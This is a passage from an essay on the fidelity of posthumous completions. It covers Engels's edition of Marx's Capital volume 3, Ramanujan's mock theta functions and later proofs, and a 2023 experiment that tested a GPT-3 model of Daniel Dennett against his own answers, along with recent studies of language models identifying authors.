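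### How good a test it was

Engels both judged the attempts and held the answer, and his judgments may have been partial. Lexis and Fireman gave similar answers, but Engels treated only Fireman's as a discovery. The preface to the 1898 English edition of *Karl Marx and the Close of His System*, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's critique of Marx, is more favorable to Lexis and says that he gave "substantially the right answer". Engels had some grounds for treating the two differently, because Fireman had specified which industries sell above value. But Lexis had also said that nothing compelled anyone to accept Marx's explanation of profit, and Engels plainly disliked Lexis's kind of economics.

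Wolf repeated gossip among professors that Engels had leaked the answer and directly inspired Schmidt's pamphlet. Engels denied it, and Schmidt's failure to answer the question supports his denial. That failure is weaker evidence that Schmidt worked independently on the falling rate of profit, where his explanation did match Marx's.

Engels probably didn't adjust Marx's answer after reading the others, though he could have done so during the nine years he spent editing the volume. Marx had explained the solution to him in the letter of 1868, and Moseley counts the chapter containing it among those Marx had almost finished. Vollgraf and Jungnickel find only about two pages of marked insertions in that part of the book, compared with 23 in the part on credit.

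The challenge has a more basic weakness as a test of fidelity, because Engels asked for a solution to an economic problem and assumed that the right solution was Marx's. The economists who replied mostly tried to solve the problem correctly rather than to reason as Marx would have. Even so, Fireman reached the core of an answer that Marx had written down about 25 years earlier.

Other economists did not recognise how close Fireman had come, and Engels complained that they had given his article an "undeservedly cool reception". Scholars of Tolkien made the opposite mistake when they praised a scene in *The Silmarillion* that Tolkien had not written. Until Engels published the answer, economists could judge only how convincing each proposal seemed, which was a poor guide to how close it was to Marx.

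### What the manuscript showed

The MEGA editors published the draft in German in a volume dated 1992. Ben Fowkes's English translation, *Marx's Economic Manuscript of 1864-1865* (2015), marks the passages that Engels used, and an appendix lists the pages he left out.

The comparison damaged Engels's claim to have kept Marx's words. Vollgraf and Jungnickel found that he left only a few sentences exactly as Marx wrote them. Many of the changes are stylistic, and Engels marked about nine-tenths of his insertions. But he usually did not mark where he cut or moved text, or where he printed a bracketed afterthought as part of the main argument. For example, Marx bracketed his remark that the poverty of the masses is the ultimate reason for crises. Without the brackets, it looks like a considered theory, and people have often quoted it as one.

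Heinrich argues that some of Engels's changes altered the theory, and one of his main examples is the falling rate of profit. Marx thought the average rate tends to fall as businesses replace workers with machines. In the table, a business that went from the proportions of industry III to those of industry I would produce 20 of surplus value per 100 instead of 40. Marx wrote about this in a single undivided chapter whose later pages turn into loose remarks. Engels split it into three chapters and called the last "Exposition of the Internal Contradictions of the Law", so many readers took it for a nearly complete theory of economic crises.

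In that chapter, Marx postponed a closer analysis of the overproduction of capital to a study of how capital appears to move in practice, including credit. Heinrich agrees with the MEGA editors that this study was to fall outside *Capital*. Engels replaced Marx's remark with "its closer analysis follows later". Readers would naturally conclude that Marx meant to supply the analysis in the pages that followed.

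In another example from Vollgraf and Jungnickel, Marx had written in parentheses that the concentration of capital in fewer hands would make capitalist production "shake" if nothing counteracted it. Engels changed "shake" to "collapse", removed the parentheses and ended a subsection with the remark. Vollgraf and Jungnickel think these changes probably encouraged socialists who expected capitalism to break down.

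Heinrich's other main example comes from the part on credit. Marx began by saying that an analysis of the credit system lay beyond his plan. Engels changed "an analysis" to "an exhaustive analysis", then built eleven chapters from what Marx had treated as one subsection. Heinrich objects that Marx had not settled whether a general theory of credit was possible, since credit might depend too much on each country's banks and laws. Critics later blamed Marx for generalising from nineteenth-century England, but it was Engels who had presented the material as general theory.

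The credit example is less clear-cut than it looks. Vollgraf and Jungnickel point out that Marx ignored his own restriction and discussed credit at length, and that his letters of 1868 suggest he probably planned to say more. Engels's "exhaustive" therefore describes the draft better than Marx's own sentence does, but Engels should still have marked the word as his.

Engels also made a plain mistake in the last part. He printed what he took for three separate fragments and told readers that a page was missing from the third. In 1985 Larissa Miskewitsch and Witali Wygodski showed that the first two fragments form a continuous text that exactly fills the gap, so Engels had already printed the missing page a little earlier in the same chapter.

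Moseley is more forgiving than Heinrich. He agrees that Engels made the draft look more organised and finished than it was, but says Engels kept the order of Marx's chapters and their overall logic. He adds that better organisation does not necessarily change the meaning of a particular passage. This is a good defence of how Engels handled the structure, but not of the changes in wording that Heinrich cites. Moseley himself calls Engels's new title misleading because it drops Marx's word for the "forms" of capital, which Moseley considers the subject of the book.

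Vollgraf and Jungnickel call Engels's edition inconsistent in every respect but also an extraordinary achievement. They think readers could always tell that the third volume was unfinished. Monthly Review reserves "a circle of hell" for professors who nitpick at the work of a man of seventy with failing sight. Engels's age and eyesight are good reasons to admire him, but they have no bearing on whether the edition is accurate.

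On the whole, Engels was faithful to the draft's structure and most of its arguments, but much less faithful to Marx's uncertainty about them. Heinrich concludes that the 1894 book is not the third volume of *Capital*. He adds that the manuscript isn't either, because Marx left some of its problems unsolved.

Engels's early critics wanted him to change more of Marx's text. Werner Sombart complained in 1894 that Engels had edited with too much reverence and should have cut the digressions. When friends later asked Karl Kautsky to correct the edition against the manuscript, he asked what guarantee readers would have that his version was truer to Marx than Engels's. He thought the only way to satisfy everyone was to print all the manuscripts, and predicted that only a few dozen scholars would want to read them.

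### Whether Marx would have kept the draft

Marx's draft was about eighteen years old when he died, whereas Mahler had worked on his Tenth Symphony the summer before his death. An edition that reproduced Marx's draft perfectly could still have misrepresented his later views.

Heinrich (2016), in *"Capital" after MEGA*, argues that in the 1870s Marx questioned the draft's results on crises and the falling rate of profit. *Unmaking of Marx's Capital* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of Heinrich's argument, presents evidence that Marx remained convinced of the falling rate and considered his account of crisis finished, at least at the theoretical level. Moseley, in *Critique of Heinrich*, denies that Marx abandoned his plan to treat capital in general separately from competition. The debate continued in *Did Engels' editing of Capital, Volume 3 distort Marx's analysis* (2024), which again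 compared the draft of the chapter on the falling rate with Engels' edition.

Marx clearly meant to replace some of the draft. Engels reports in his preface that Marx spent years studying Russian statistics for a new version of the part on ground rent, which was to use Russia as its main example, as the first volume had used England. Marx never wrote the new version, so Engels had to print the old one.

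The solution to the problem of equal profits was probably safer. Heinrich's doubts concern other parts of the theory, and Marx had repeated the solution to Engels in 1868. Moseley also mentions about thirty pages from 1867 and 1868 in which Marx worked on prices when industries differ in how fast their capital turns over and in how much surplus value their workers produce. Marx's table leaves out both complications. He was evidently still developing the idea, so he would probably have kept the principle but might have presented a more complicated version.

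### Whether the solution is right

The solution could be wrong even if Engels reported it faithfully and Marx would have kept it. Böhm-Bawerk thought it contradicted the first volume, which assumes that commodities exchange according to the labour in them, whereas the solution implies that most do not. Marx's defenders reply that the law of value still holds for the economy as a whole, because total prices equal total values.

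The table also has a technical fault, because it changes the prices of what the industries sell but not of what they buy. Suppose industry V gets all its machinery and materials from industry II. In the table, V pays their full value of 95, but II now sells its product at 122 instead of 130, so V should pay only about 89. That lower cost would change the average profit and every other price. Marx noticed the difficulty but did not correct the table.

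In 1907 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz recalculated prices for buyers and sellers together. After this correction, total prices and total profits cannot in general both equal the totals Marx gave. Some Marxist economists answer that purchases should count at the prices capitalists paid at the time, which restores both equalities. Economists can check each calculation, but unlike mathematicians with a formula of Ramanujan's, they cannot settle the dispute by proof, because they disagree about what the law of value means.

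Engels may therefore have graded the other answers against one that was wrong. If an economist had sent him Bortkiewicz's calculation in 1890, it would have improved on Marx's but agreed with it less, and Engels would probably have graded it lower than Fireman's.

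## Ramanujan's last letter and lost notebook

Like Marx, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan left a theory unfinished when he died in 1920, aged 32, but other mathematicians could prove or disprove his claims. They proved most of them and built a general theory around them. They also found that the modern definition of his central idea does not match his own description, so people can complete a work correctly but not as its author meant.

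### What Ramanujan told Hardy

Ramanujan taught himself mathematics in South India, then spent five years in Cambridge working with G. H. Hardy. On 12 January 1920, back in India and about three months from death, he wrote to Hardy about functions he called "mock" theta functions. In *Ramanujan's Deathbed Letter*, Rolen quotes his claim that they "enter into mathematics as beautifully as the ordinary theta functions". The first few pages of the letter are lost, according to Science News' *Functional Family*. The surviving pages contain a loose description of the functions and 17 examples, which Ramanujan sorted into orders 3, 5 and 7 without explaining what he meant by "order".

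A theta function is an infinite sum such as 1 − 2q + 2q⁴ − 2q⁹ + …, in which the exponents are square numbers. The variable q can be a complex number, pictured as a point on a plane, and the sum has a definite value when q is inside the circle of radius 1 around zero. In Schneider (2012), *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook*, a set of interviews, the number theorist Ken Ono compares theta functions to sine and cosine. A sine wave repeats every 360 degrees. A theta function has a more complicated symmetry, which links its behaviour near one point on the circle to its behaviour near others. Ramanujan used the name "theta function" for a family of functions with this kind of symmetry, now called modular forms.

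His first example was

f(q) = 1 + q/(1 + q)² + q⁴/((1 + q)²(1 + q²)²) + …

The numerators are powers of q with square exponents, as in a theta function, and they make the later terms shrink quickly when q is well inside the circle. Each new term has one more squared factor in its denominator. The factor 1 + q is zero at q = −1, so f becomes enormous as q approaches −1. The factor 1 + q² has the same effect near i, the square root of −1, and later factors have it near infinitely many other points on the circle.

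Ramanujan compared f with a function b that is, apart from a minor adjustment, an ordinary theta function in his sense:

b(q) = (1 − q)(1 − q³)(1 − q⁵)… × (1 − 2q + 2q⁴ − 2q⁹ + …)

At q = −0.9, f is about −265.7 and b is about 269.4, so their sum is only 3.7. At q = −0.99, each is around ten billion billion in size, but their sum is still just under 4. So close to −1, f behaves almost exactly like −b. Near i, however, adding b makes the result larger, and Ramanujan had to subtract it instead. The function f behaves like a theta function near every such point, but the theta function differs between points. Ramanujan called f "mock" because he believed that no single theta function would match it at all of them.

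Mathematicians usually restate his description as three conditions. The function must grow exponentially near infinitely many of these points on the circle. Near each point, it must differ from some theta function by only a bounded amount. No single theta function may satisfy this second condition at every point. Ramanujan admitted that he had "not proved rigorously" that his examples met the last condition, though he found it "inconceivable" that they would not.

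This restatement is partly a reconstruction. Folsom, in *Asymptotics and Ramanujan's mock theta functions*, attributes the three conditions to Ramanujan but notes that he did not write them in exactly this form. *Mock Theta Function Identities Deriving from Bilateral Basic Hypergeometric Series* (2019) credits one interpretation to George Andrews and Dean Hickerson and a similar one to Basil Gordon and Richard McIntosh, who also distinguished "strong" mock theta functions from the rest. The three conditions leave out the format of the series Ramanujan started from, which he called "Eulerian".

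### Watson's proofs and the papers in Cambridge

The British mathematician G. N. Watson discussed the letter in a 1935 lecture called "The Final Problem". According to Zagier's *Ramanujan's mock theta functions and their applications* (2007), Watson proved every formula and approximation that Ramanujan had given for the functions of order 3. To do so, he first derived some new formulas, though it turned out that Ramanujan already had some of them. According to MathWorld, two formulas in Ramanujan's unpublished papers match equations that Watson published in 1936.

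Watson probably hadn't seen those papers. Bruce Berndt, who later edited them, thinks Hardy passed them on in the late 1930s at the earliest. If so, this was an accidental sealed-answer test, and Watson did well on it. But he had an advantage over anyone completing a symphony, because a formula has to be true. Two good mathematicians who study the same functions are fairly likely to find the same results, even if they reason quite differently.

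After Watson died, two colleagues saved the papers from being burned, and the papers went to the library of Trinity College, Cambridge, where George Andrews found them in 1976. The "lost notebook" is a pile of loose sheets. Its 138 written sides contain more than six hundred formulas and hardly any words or proofs. The phrase "mock theta function" never appears, but Andrews had written his doctoral thesis on these functions and recognised them at once. The mathematician Emma Lehmer said the only comparable find would be Beethoven's Tenth Symphony in an old box. Ramanujan's sheets are more useful than what survives of Beethoven's Tenth, because many contain complete statements that others can test.

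Andrews and Berndt published their edition of the lost notebook, with proofs, in five volumes between 2005 and 2018. Berndt had already edited Ramanujan's earlier notebooks, where he counted more than 3,200 results and found no more than half a dozen wrong. He told Schneider that the lost notebook has more errors, though he gave no total. Some entries were speculative, and others were incomplete because Ramanujan was dying.

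An editor who finds a false formula can usually work out a true one close to it. If Ramanujan left out a symbol in his haste, a slip like Mahler's miscopied C sharp in bar 74 of his Tenth, the corrected formula is what he meant. If he guessed wrong, the corrected formula improves on his but isn't what he meant. A proof that the entry is false doesn't show whether he made a slip or guessed wrong.

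### Zwegers's theory

For decades, mathematicians proved Ramanujan's formulas one at a time without knowing what the functions he gave as examples had in common. The physicist Freeman Dyson compared these functions to "beautiful butterflies that Ramanujan happened to find" and said a scientist would also want a theory of evolution to fit them into. The lack of a theory made the proofs hard. For example, Hickerson proved the lost notebook's ten formulas about the functions of order 5 only in 1988, after what Zagier calls "heroic efforts".

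Sander Zwegers, a Dutch doctoral student, found the missing theory in his 2002 thesis, *Mock Theta Functions*. A mock theta function lacks the symmetry of a theta function, but Zwegers showed that one can restore the symmetry exactly by multiplying the function by a suitable power of q and adding a calculable correction term. This term is built from another theta function, which Zagier calls the "shadow". The correction term is less well behaved than the mock theta function, which helps to explain why people had not found the corrected function earlier.

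This theory makes Hickerson's ten formulas almost routine to prove. Mathematicians check that both sides of a formula need the same correction, then compare the first few coefficients (the numbers that multiply the powers of q). They can also produce as many new examples as they like.

The theory also let mathematicians finish a calculation Ramanujan had started. He had claimed an approximate formula for the coefficients of f. For the coefficient of q⁹⁹, it gives about 17,466, while the true value is 17,503. Andrews conjectured an exact formula in 1964, and Kathrin Bringmann and Ono proved it four decades later using Zwegers's work. *Transcendental formulas for the coefficients of Ramanujan's mock theta functions* (Andersen and Anderson, 2025) proves exact formulas for all 17 examples.

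Zagier used the theory to define a mock theta function as, roughly, a series that gains the symmetry of a theta function when one adds a correction whose shadow is of a particular simple type. He called Ramanujan's Eulerian format "a complete red herring" for understanding why the functions are special. He may well be right about the mathematics, but Ramanujan began his own description with that format.

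### The two papers of 2013

By this point mathematicians had proved a great deal about Ramanujan's examples but had not checked whether they fitted his description. Watson had shown only that the functions of order 3 are not themselves theta functions, which is much weaker than Ramanujan's last condition. Berndt pointed out that nobody had proved that any of the examples "are really mock theta functions according to his definition".

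In *Ramanujan's mock theta functions* (2013), Griffin, Ono and Rolen proved that no single theta function cancels all the exponential growth of any of the 17 examples. They argued by contradiction, supposing that a theta function g did so for one example. Zwegers had shown that the example plus its correction has full symmetry, and subtracting g keeps that symmetry without affecting the correction. By a theorem of Bruinier and Funke, a function of this kind with a nonzero correction must grow exponentially near at least one point, and the symmetry spreads this growth to infinitely many points. The correction dies away there, so the growth must come from the example minus g, which contradicts the assumption that g cancelled all of it. They also had to rule out theta functions with a slightly different symmetry from the example's.

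Ramanujan was therefore right about something he said he could not prove. But in the same year Robert Rhoades showed that Ramanujan's definition and the modern one are not equivalent, even though the 17 examples satisfy both.

Ramanujan described how a mock theta function behaves near certain points, whereas Zagier specified the symmetry it must have after correction. Zagier's definition also requires a weight of one half, where "weight" is a number that describes how the function scales under the symmetry. Ramanujan's description doesn't mention weight. Folsom describes a 2016 theorem by Choi, Lim and Rhoades about functions of any weight that Zwegers's kind of correction makes symmetric. For each of these functions, a finite set of theta functions is enough to match it near all the relevant points. Functions of other weights therefore seem to fit Ramanujan's description, but Zagier's definition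 excludes them.

Nobody has found a mistake in the modern theory, and it has been very useful. But it is not an account of what Ramanujan meant by a mock theta function, and Zagier did not present it as one. We can't tell from the 17 examples which definition Ramanujan would have preferred. He might have gladly adopted Zagier's if he had lived to see it, but he never made that decision, because he had no theory of corrections and shadows to choose.

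The lost notebook leaves a similar question open. It contains functions that later mathematicians called mock theta functions and assigned to orders 6 and 10. Andrews had good reason to group them with the functions in the letter, but MathWorld notes that Ramanujan did not explicitly identify them as mock theta functions.

Some later work stayed closer to what Ramanujan did in the letter. He claimed that some theta function matches f near each point, and he also wrote down b and said where to add it and where to subtract it. Folsom, Ono and Rhoades, in *Mock theta functions and quantum modular forms*, worked out exactly what remains after the growth cancels, such as the 4 at q = −1. Bringmann and Rolen (2014), in *Radial limits of mock theta functions*, then gave a method for finding the matching theta functions for any mock theta function of weight one half. They started from a master function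 that generates all the others and found that each version of it needs at most three theta functions.

### What the proofs reveal about how he reasoned

The introduction to *Cone Vertex Algebras, Mock Theta Functions, and Umbral Moonshine Modules* (2025) mentions that Ramanujan never explained how he discovered his examples. Later proofs are weak evidence of how he did, because a true formula usually has many proofs. Mathematicians are still publishing more, as in *Appell function proofs of recent and old mock theta function identities* (2026). A proof, even one written by an AI system and checked by a computer, establishes that Ramanujan's formula is true, but he may have found the formula in a completely different way. He can't have used Zwegers's method as it stands, because mathematicians defined the functions it relies on long after his death.

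A proof that uses only older tools is slightly more informative. Zudilin's *On three theorems of Folsom, Ono and Rhoades* (2013) gives an elementary proof of the claim about f and b, which Ramanujan told Hardy he had proved. This makes it more believable that Ramanujan had a proof, but it doesn't show that his was the same. The proof by Folsom and colleagues depends on a formula from the lost notebook, so Ramanujan had at least one of its ingredients, although the proof combines that formula with a function that Zwegers introduced.

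In his 1935 lecture, which Folsom quotes, Watson took Ramanujan's remark about lacking a rigorous proof as a sign that he was not fully convinced. Watson concluded that Ramanujan had probably not found the exact formulas, presented later in the lecture, for how f changes under the symmetry. I don't find this persuasive. Watson had those formulas and still could not prove the last condition, which nobody managed to prove for another 78 years, so Ramanujan could have known them too and still have written what he did.

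The people who have worked most closely on Ramanujan's papers disagree about how his mind worked. Ono told Schneider that Ramanujan's findings came to him as visions and that he saw no need for rigorous proofs. Andrews recalled stories that the goddess Namagiri whispered formulas to Ramanujan in his sleep. Berndt thinks people make too much of this, and that Ramanujan reasoned deductively like any other mathematician, only better. When Berndt asked Ramanujan's widow, Janaki, whether her husband was religious, she said he was not, and that he never went to the temple because he was "too busy doing his sums".

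Their disagreement matters to anyone reconstructing his methods. If Berndt is right, an editor can sensibly guess at a derivation from the formulas Ramanujan knew and the techniques he used elsewhere. If the formulas came to him as Ono describes, there may be no derivation to recover. The lack of written proofs doesn't settle the question. Because paper was expensive, Ramanujan did most of his work on a slate and copied down only the results he wanted to keep, so he may have erased hundreds of proofs.

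A few of his arguments do survive. Among the papers with the lost notebook, Berndt found a two-page manuscript on how closely fractions can approximate certain powers of e, the base of natural logarithms. Ramanujan had found the best possible approximation, which nobody else published until 1978, and had tried to prove that it was the best. His attempt gives Berndt's view some support, since he was plainly reasoning step by step. The proof was wrong, but Berndt repaired it without much difficulty, so mathematicians can now rely on it. Anyone trying to imitate Ramanujan would still learn more from the faulty original.

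## A language model of Daniel Dennett, tested against the living author

Mathematicians could check whether Ramanujan's formulas were true, but he was no longer alive to say what he had meant. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was still alive when a small team built a language model of him. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) compared the model's answers to ten questions with Dennett's own. Friedrich Engels also had the author's answer when he challenged other economists, but he asked them to solve a problem correctly, while the model only had to answer as Dennett would, even if Dennett was wrong.

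The team used GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020 and now several generations out of date, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The human judges' mistakes are more useful, because people could make them when judging any imitation.

### How the experiment worked

GPT-3 writes one word at a time, much as the Bonn team's system composed one note at a time. Anna Strasser's team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They had earlier tried the same thing with Immanuel Kant. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Strasser says they chose Dennett partly because they could ask him what he thought of the results.

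Dennett first wrote a paragraph in answer to each question, on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will. The team then put each question to the model in the form of an interview with Dennett. According to Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Results*, they kept the first four answers that were long enough and did not contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which excluded about a third of the responses. They cut the answers to roughly the length of Dennett's and made the punctuation uniform. Unlike Walter Werzowa, who picked the best of the machine-made Beethoven, they did not select answers for quality.

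In *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, Strasser (2023) reports that a plagiarism checker found only 5 per cent overall similarity between the model's answers and a collection of texts that included the training material. The only matching strings were stock phrases that analytic philosophers like to use, so the model was not simply quoting Dennett.

Judges saw each question with five answers in random order, one by Dennett and four by the model. They guessed which answer was Dennett's. The experts and blog readers also rated each answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say").

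### How often the judges found Dennett

| Judges | Number of people | Questions each | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 10 | 48% |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 5 | 24% |
| Blind guessing | | | 20% |

The team had predicted that the experts would get at least 80 per cent right. None of them got all ten, and only one got nine. The blog readers did nearly as well, but most of them were not beginners, since 57 per cent reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64 per cent had read more than 100 pages of Dennett.

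GPT-3 could sometimes produce a convincing paragraph, but most of its paragraphs were noticeably less like Dennett than his own. Each question had one answer from Dennett and four from the model. Dennett's got 51 per cent of the experts' votes, and the average machine answer got about 12 per cent. According to Schwitzgebel, the experts also gave Dennett's answers an average rating of 3.5 and the model's 2.3. People have sometimes made too much of the test scores, as *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, does when it says that models such as GPT-3 can produce texts comparable to those of professional philosophers, including Dennett.

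Some of the machine answers misstated Dennett's views. One answer to a question about whether people have free will and which kinds of freedom are worth having was that most people don't want any kind worth having, although Dennett had subtitled a book *The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting*. Another answer described his book *Freedom Evolves* as due out the next year, although he had published it in 2003. The model was probably reproducing something he wrote shortly before then.

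The experts could not ask follow-up questions, which would have exposed such errors quickly. Schwitzgebel stressed that the experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He had no doubt that the experts would soon have identified the model in a longer conversation.

### Two questions on which a machine answer won

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the machine answers than chose Dennett's. The hardest question asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a chess-playing machine's beliefs are convenient fictions while ours are something more. The experts voted as follows:

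| Answer, in brief | Written by | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, such as those of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT | model | 11 |
| People and chess computers differ, but not because the computer has special inner representations | model | 8 |
| Today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents that can act on them | Dennett | 5 |
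| Such a robot is possible but would be very difficult to build | model | 1 |
| You should build one that learns, reasons and acts | model | 0 |

Dennett's answer got no more votes than blind guessing would have given it. Because of a counting error, the answer about inner representations was longer than the rules allowed. The extra length may have won it some votes, but it doesn't explain why the answer about Brooks came first.

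The experts had good reason to prefer the answer about Brooks. Dennett was famous for the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. The best way to predict a chess program's next move, for example, is to suppose that it believes its queen is in danger and wants to protect it. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett held that anything we can predict well in this way has beliefs, explicitly including chess machines. He also liked to mention Brooks's robots. An expert who remembered this would naturally reject an answer saying that smart machines have no beliefs.

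The clearest example of typicality bias is that 20 of 25 experts passed over Dennett's real answer when it was in front of them. Richard Maunder showed the same bias when he held Süssmayr to stricter part-writing than Mozart's own, but he had no completion by Mozart to compare with Süssmayr's.

The style of Dennett's answer gave clues that it was his. It ended by recommending the old-fashioned way of making a robot with beliefs, which is to "have a baby." Schwitzgebel thought this had a wit that the machine answers lacked. The experts who voted for the answer about Brooks seem to have given more weight to the familiar doctrine than to the joke.

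Doctrine was less of a problem on the question of free will. Dennett was a compatibilist, someone who thinks we can have free will even if earlier events determine everything we do. He answered that the questioner had free will, since anyone who asks for reasons and considers whether they are persuasive has a kind of freedom they would hate to lose. Without it, he added, "We'd have to institutionalize you." But 11 experts chose a machine answer that called the question huge and complex and began to list types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Most compatibilists could have written that, so the experts accepted an answer typical of Dennett's school rather than of Dennett.

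Relying on what is typical of Dennett presumably helped the experts with the questions they got right, and they had little else to go on. It fails when an author says something new, as an emulated researcher would often need to. The model has a similar bias, because it learned to continue text in the ways most common in its training material. If the judges expect a typical Dennett answer and the model produces one, they won't notice when Dennett himself would have said something unusual.

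### Whether Dennett's answer was the right one

Schwitzgebel reports that Dennett later wished he had added a sentence to his own answer about robots, because he still insisted that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, to which we can attribute beliefs about the position and a desire for checkmate. That sentence would have brought his answer much closer to the one the experts preferred.

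Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, gives a different explanation. By the end of his career, Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI and had warned about "counterfeit people", but those warnings were a small part of his writing, so the model was arguably more faithful to his published work as a whole than he was.

Dennett may have both become more sceptical and put his view too bluntly in a short paragraph. His wish to add a sentence suggests that bluntness was a large part of the explanation. In that case, the 11 experts misidentified his answer but were less wrong about his views. Even an answer from the living author may therefore be an imperfect standard. The team could have measured this by asking Dennett the same questions some months later and comparing his answers.

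If the problem was that Dennett had changed his mind, the model's builders could have given his recent writings more weight. A reader suggested this to Schwitzgebel, who thought it should be possible but warned that relying too much on a small body of text can make a model's output strange or unstable. Christopher Tolkien faced a similar choice between his father's latest plans and his fullest text.

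Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him, describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. Sharma uses "fidelity" to mean staying close to what the person has already written, so a perfectly faithful replica could only quote. On this definition, the model's answer about Brooks was more faithful than Dennett's own. But if fidelity means agreement with what the author would have decided, a faithful model sometimes has to depart from most of what the author wrote.

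The philosopher Peter Singer has also disagreed with his replica, a chatbot that Sankalpa Ghose built with him. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) asked the chatbot whether scientists should stop experimenting on roundworms that might be sentient. It first defended the research, then gradually moved towards a more cautious policy when Häyry pressed it. Singer thought this much too lenient towards the worms. Häyry wonders whether the chatbot was right about what Singer's published work implies, and whether Singer should be the final authority on it.

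Häyry's question is fair, but the example doesn't support the chatbot very well. Both he and Singer had noticed that it tended to avoid confrontation, and it may have become more cautious because Häyry was pushing it in that direction, not because of anything in Singer's books. A body of work can also imply something that its author would refuse to accept. A reader might therefore trust the chatbot over Singer on what follows from his principles, but not on what he would say.

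### What nobody asked Dennett to grade

The experiment measured how well people could pick out the text Dennett wrote, which is not quite the same as how well the model reproduced his views. An expert who chose a machine answer would have been marked wrong even if that answer stated Dennett's view perfectly in different words.

The published results contain only Dennett's general impression of the 40 machine answers, although he could have graded them for agreement with his views. He told Vice that most were "pretty good", a few were nonsense or completely failed to get his views right, and a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado." This is encouraging for GPT-3, though "a few" could mean three answers or eight.

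Being willing to sign an answer is also a lower standard than giving it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) warns writers that agreeing with a machine's text is very different from producing the thought themselves. Dennett might have agreed with several answers to the free-will question that he would not have written himself. Arthur C. Clarke's approval of Frederik Pohl's ending likewise doesn't show that Clarke would have written it.

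The grades can no longer be collected because Dennett died in April 2024. Karpus and Strasser (2025) report in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* that the team then deleted the model, as it had agreed with him.

No known study repeats the experiment with a newer model and a living author. The closest is *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), in which a language model impersonated 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had answered a survey. This tests whether a model can reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, which it could do while getting many individuals wrong. The paper also notes that language models may be slow to follow a change of opinion because their output mostly reflects past views in their training data. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used newer models than GPT-3, but tested whether they could pass for a human, not for a particular person.

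### Models that can name an author

Language models have meanwhile become very good at the judges' task of recognising an author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right person for 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews or their authors' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also named the reviewer for 78 per cent of recent reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, and at least one author for 46 per cent of new papers on language processing.

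Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data, as Fable 5.2's results show. Since outsiders can't inspect that data, Desai and colleagues used stand-ins such as how often someone posts on Reddit. They also had the model rate its own familiarity with each name from 0 to 3.

| Texts | Authors it had probably seen least | Correct | Authors it had probably seen most | Correct |
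|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | no posts in that forum in the past year | 2% | more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% | more than 10,000 reader ratings | 100% |
| Conference reviews | familiarity rated 0 | 0% | familiarity rated 3 | 76% |

Dennett wrote a lot, and others wrote a lot about him, so a current model could probably identify him from a paragraph fairly often. It might not even need to recognise him to pick out his answer in the old quiz. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detects 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flags only about one human text in 10,000. A judge that accurate could find the one human answer out of five without considering what it says about robots. The quiz answers may be harder to classify, because they are only a paragraph long and the texts in the detection test averaged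 about 750 words. Strasser notes that in early 2023 the first version of a detector called GPTZero judged all 40 of the machine answers to be human-like.

### What recognising an author can show

The models identify authors by more than prose style. Desai and colleagues had one model rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. Accuracy on a set of private reviews then fell from about 41 per cent to about 15 per cent for the two models they tested. But given 34 stories by authors it rated as very familiar, Claude Opus 5.5 named 32 of the authors before the rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards. It could often identify those authors from what they wrote about and how they developed it.

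A model that can recognise an author's writing this well still can't judge whether a new answer is one the author would give. A recogniser identifies who wrote a text, and we already know that the researcher didn't write the answers of an emulated researcher. A perfect recogniser would therefore reject every answer from the emulation, however faithful. If a recogniser names the researcher as the author, it is wrong, and its error shows only that the answer resembles the researcher's writing.

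An answer can resemble Dennett's writing and still misstate his view. If someone reversed his answer to say that today's smart machines do have beliefs, because they can act on them, but kept the remark about having a baby, nearly all the clues to his authorship would remain. A model might well still name Dennett as the author. A student's flat summary of his actual view would be more faithful but much harder to trace to him.

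Desai and colleagues also showed that an imitation can pass as its target's writing. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, had it write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written them. Of 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it named 74 (45 per cent) from at least one imitation. Nobody asked the account holders whether they agreed with what the imitations said. The same model was also both imitator and judge, so it may have recognised habits that it wrongly associates with those people, and someone who knew them might not have been convinced.

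Recognition tests are more useful as a warning that a model may imitate someone poorly. Opus 5.5 imitated 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor could identify from real comments, and it did not name the target from any of those imitations. If a model can't recognise a researcher from their real papers, it probably hasn't learned enough from them to answer as that researcher would, unless its builders supply the papers. Before asking the model anything new, the builders can easily test whether it recognises the researcher from papers published after its training ended.

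## The criteria compared and how the disputes ended

The table sets the eight cases side by side, with the main criterion people used to judge each completion.

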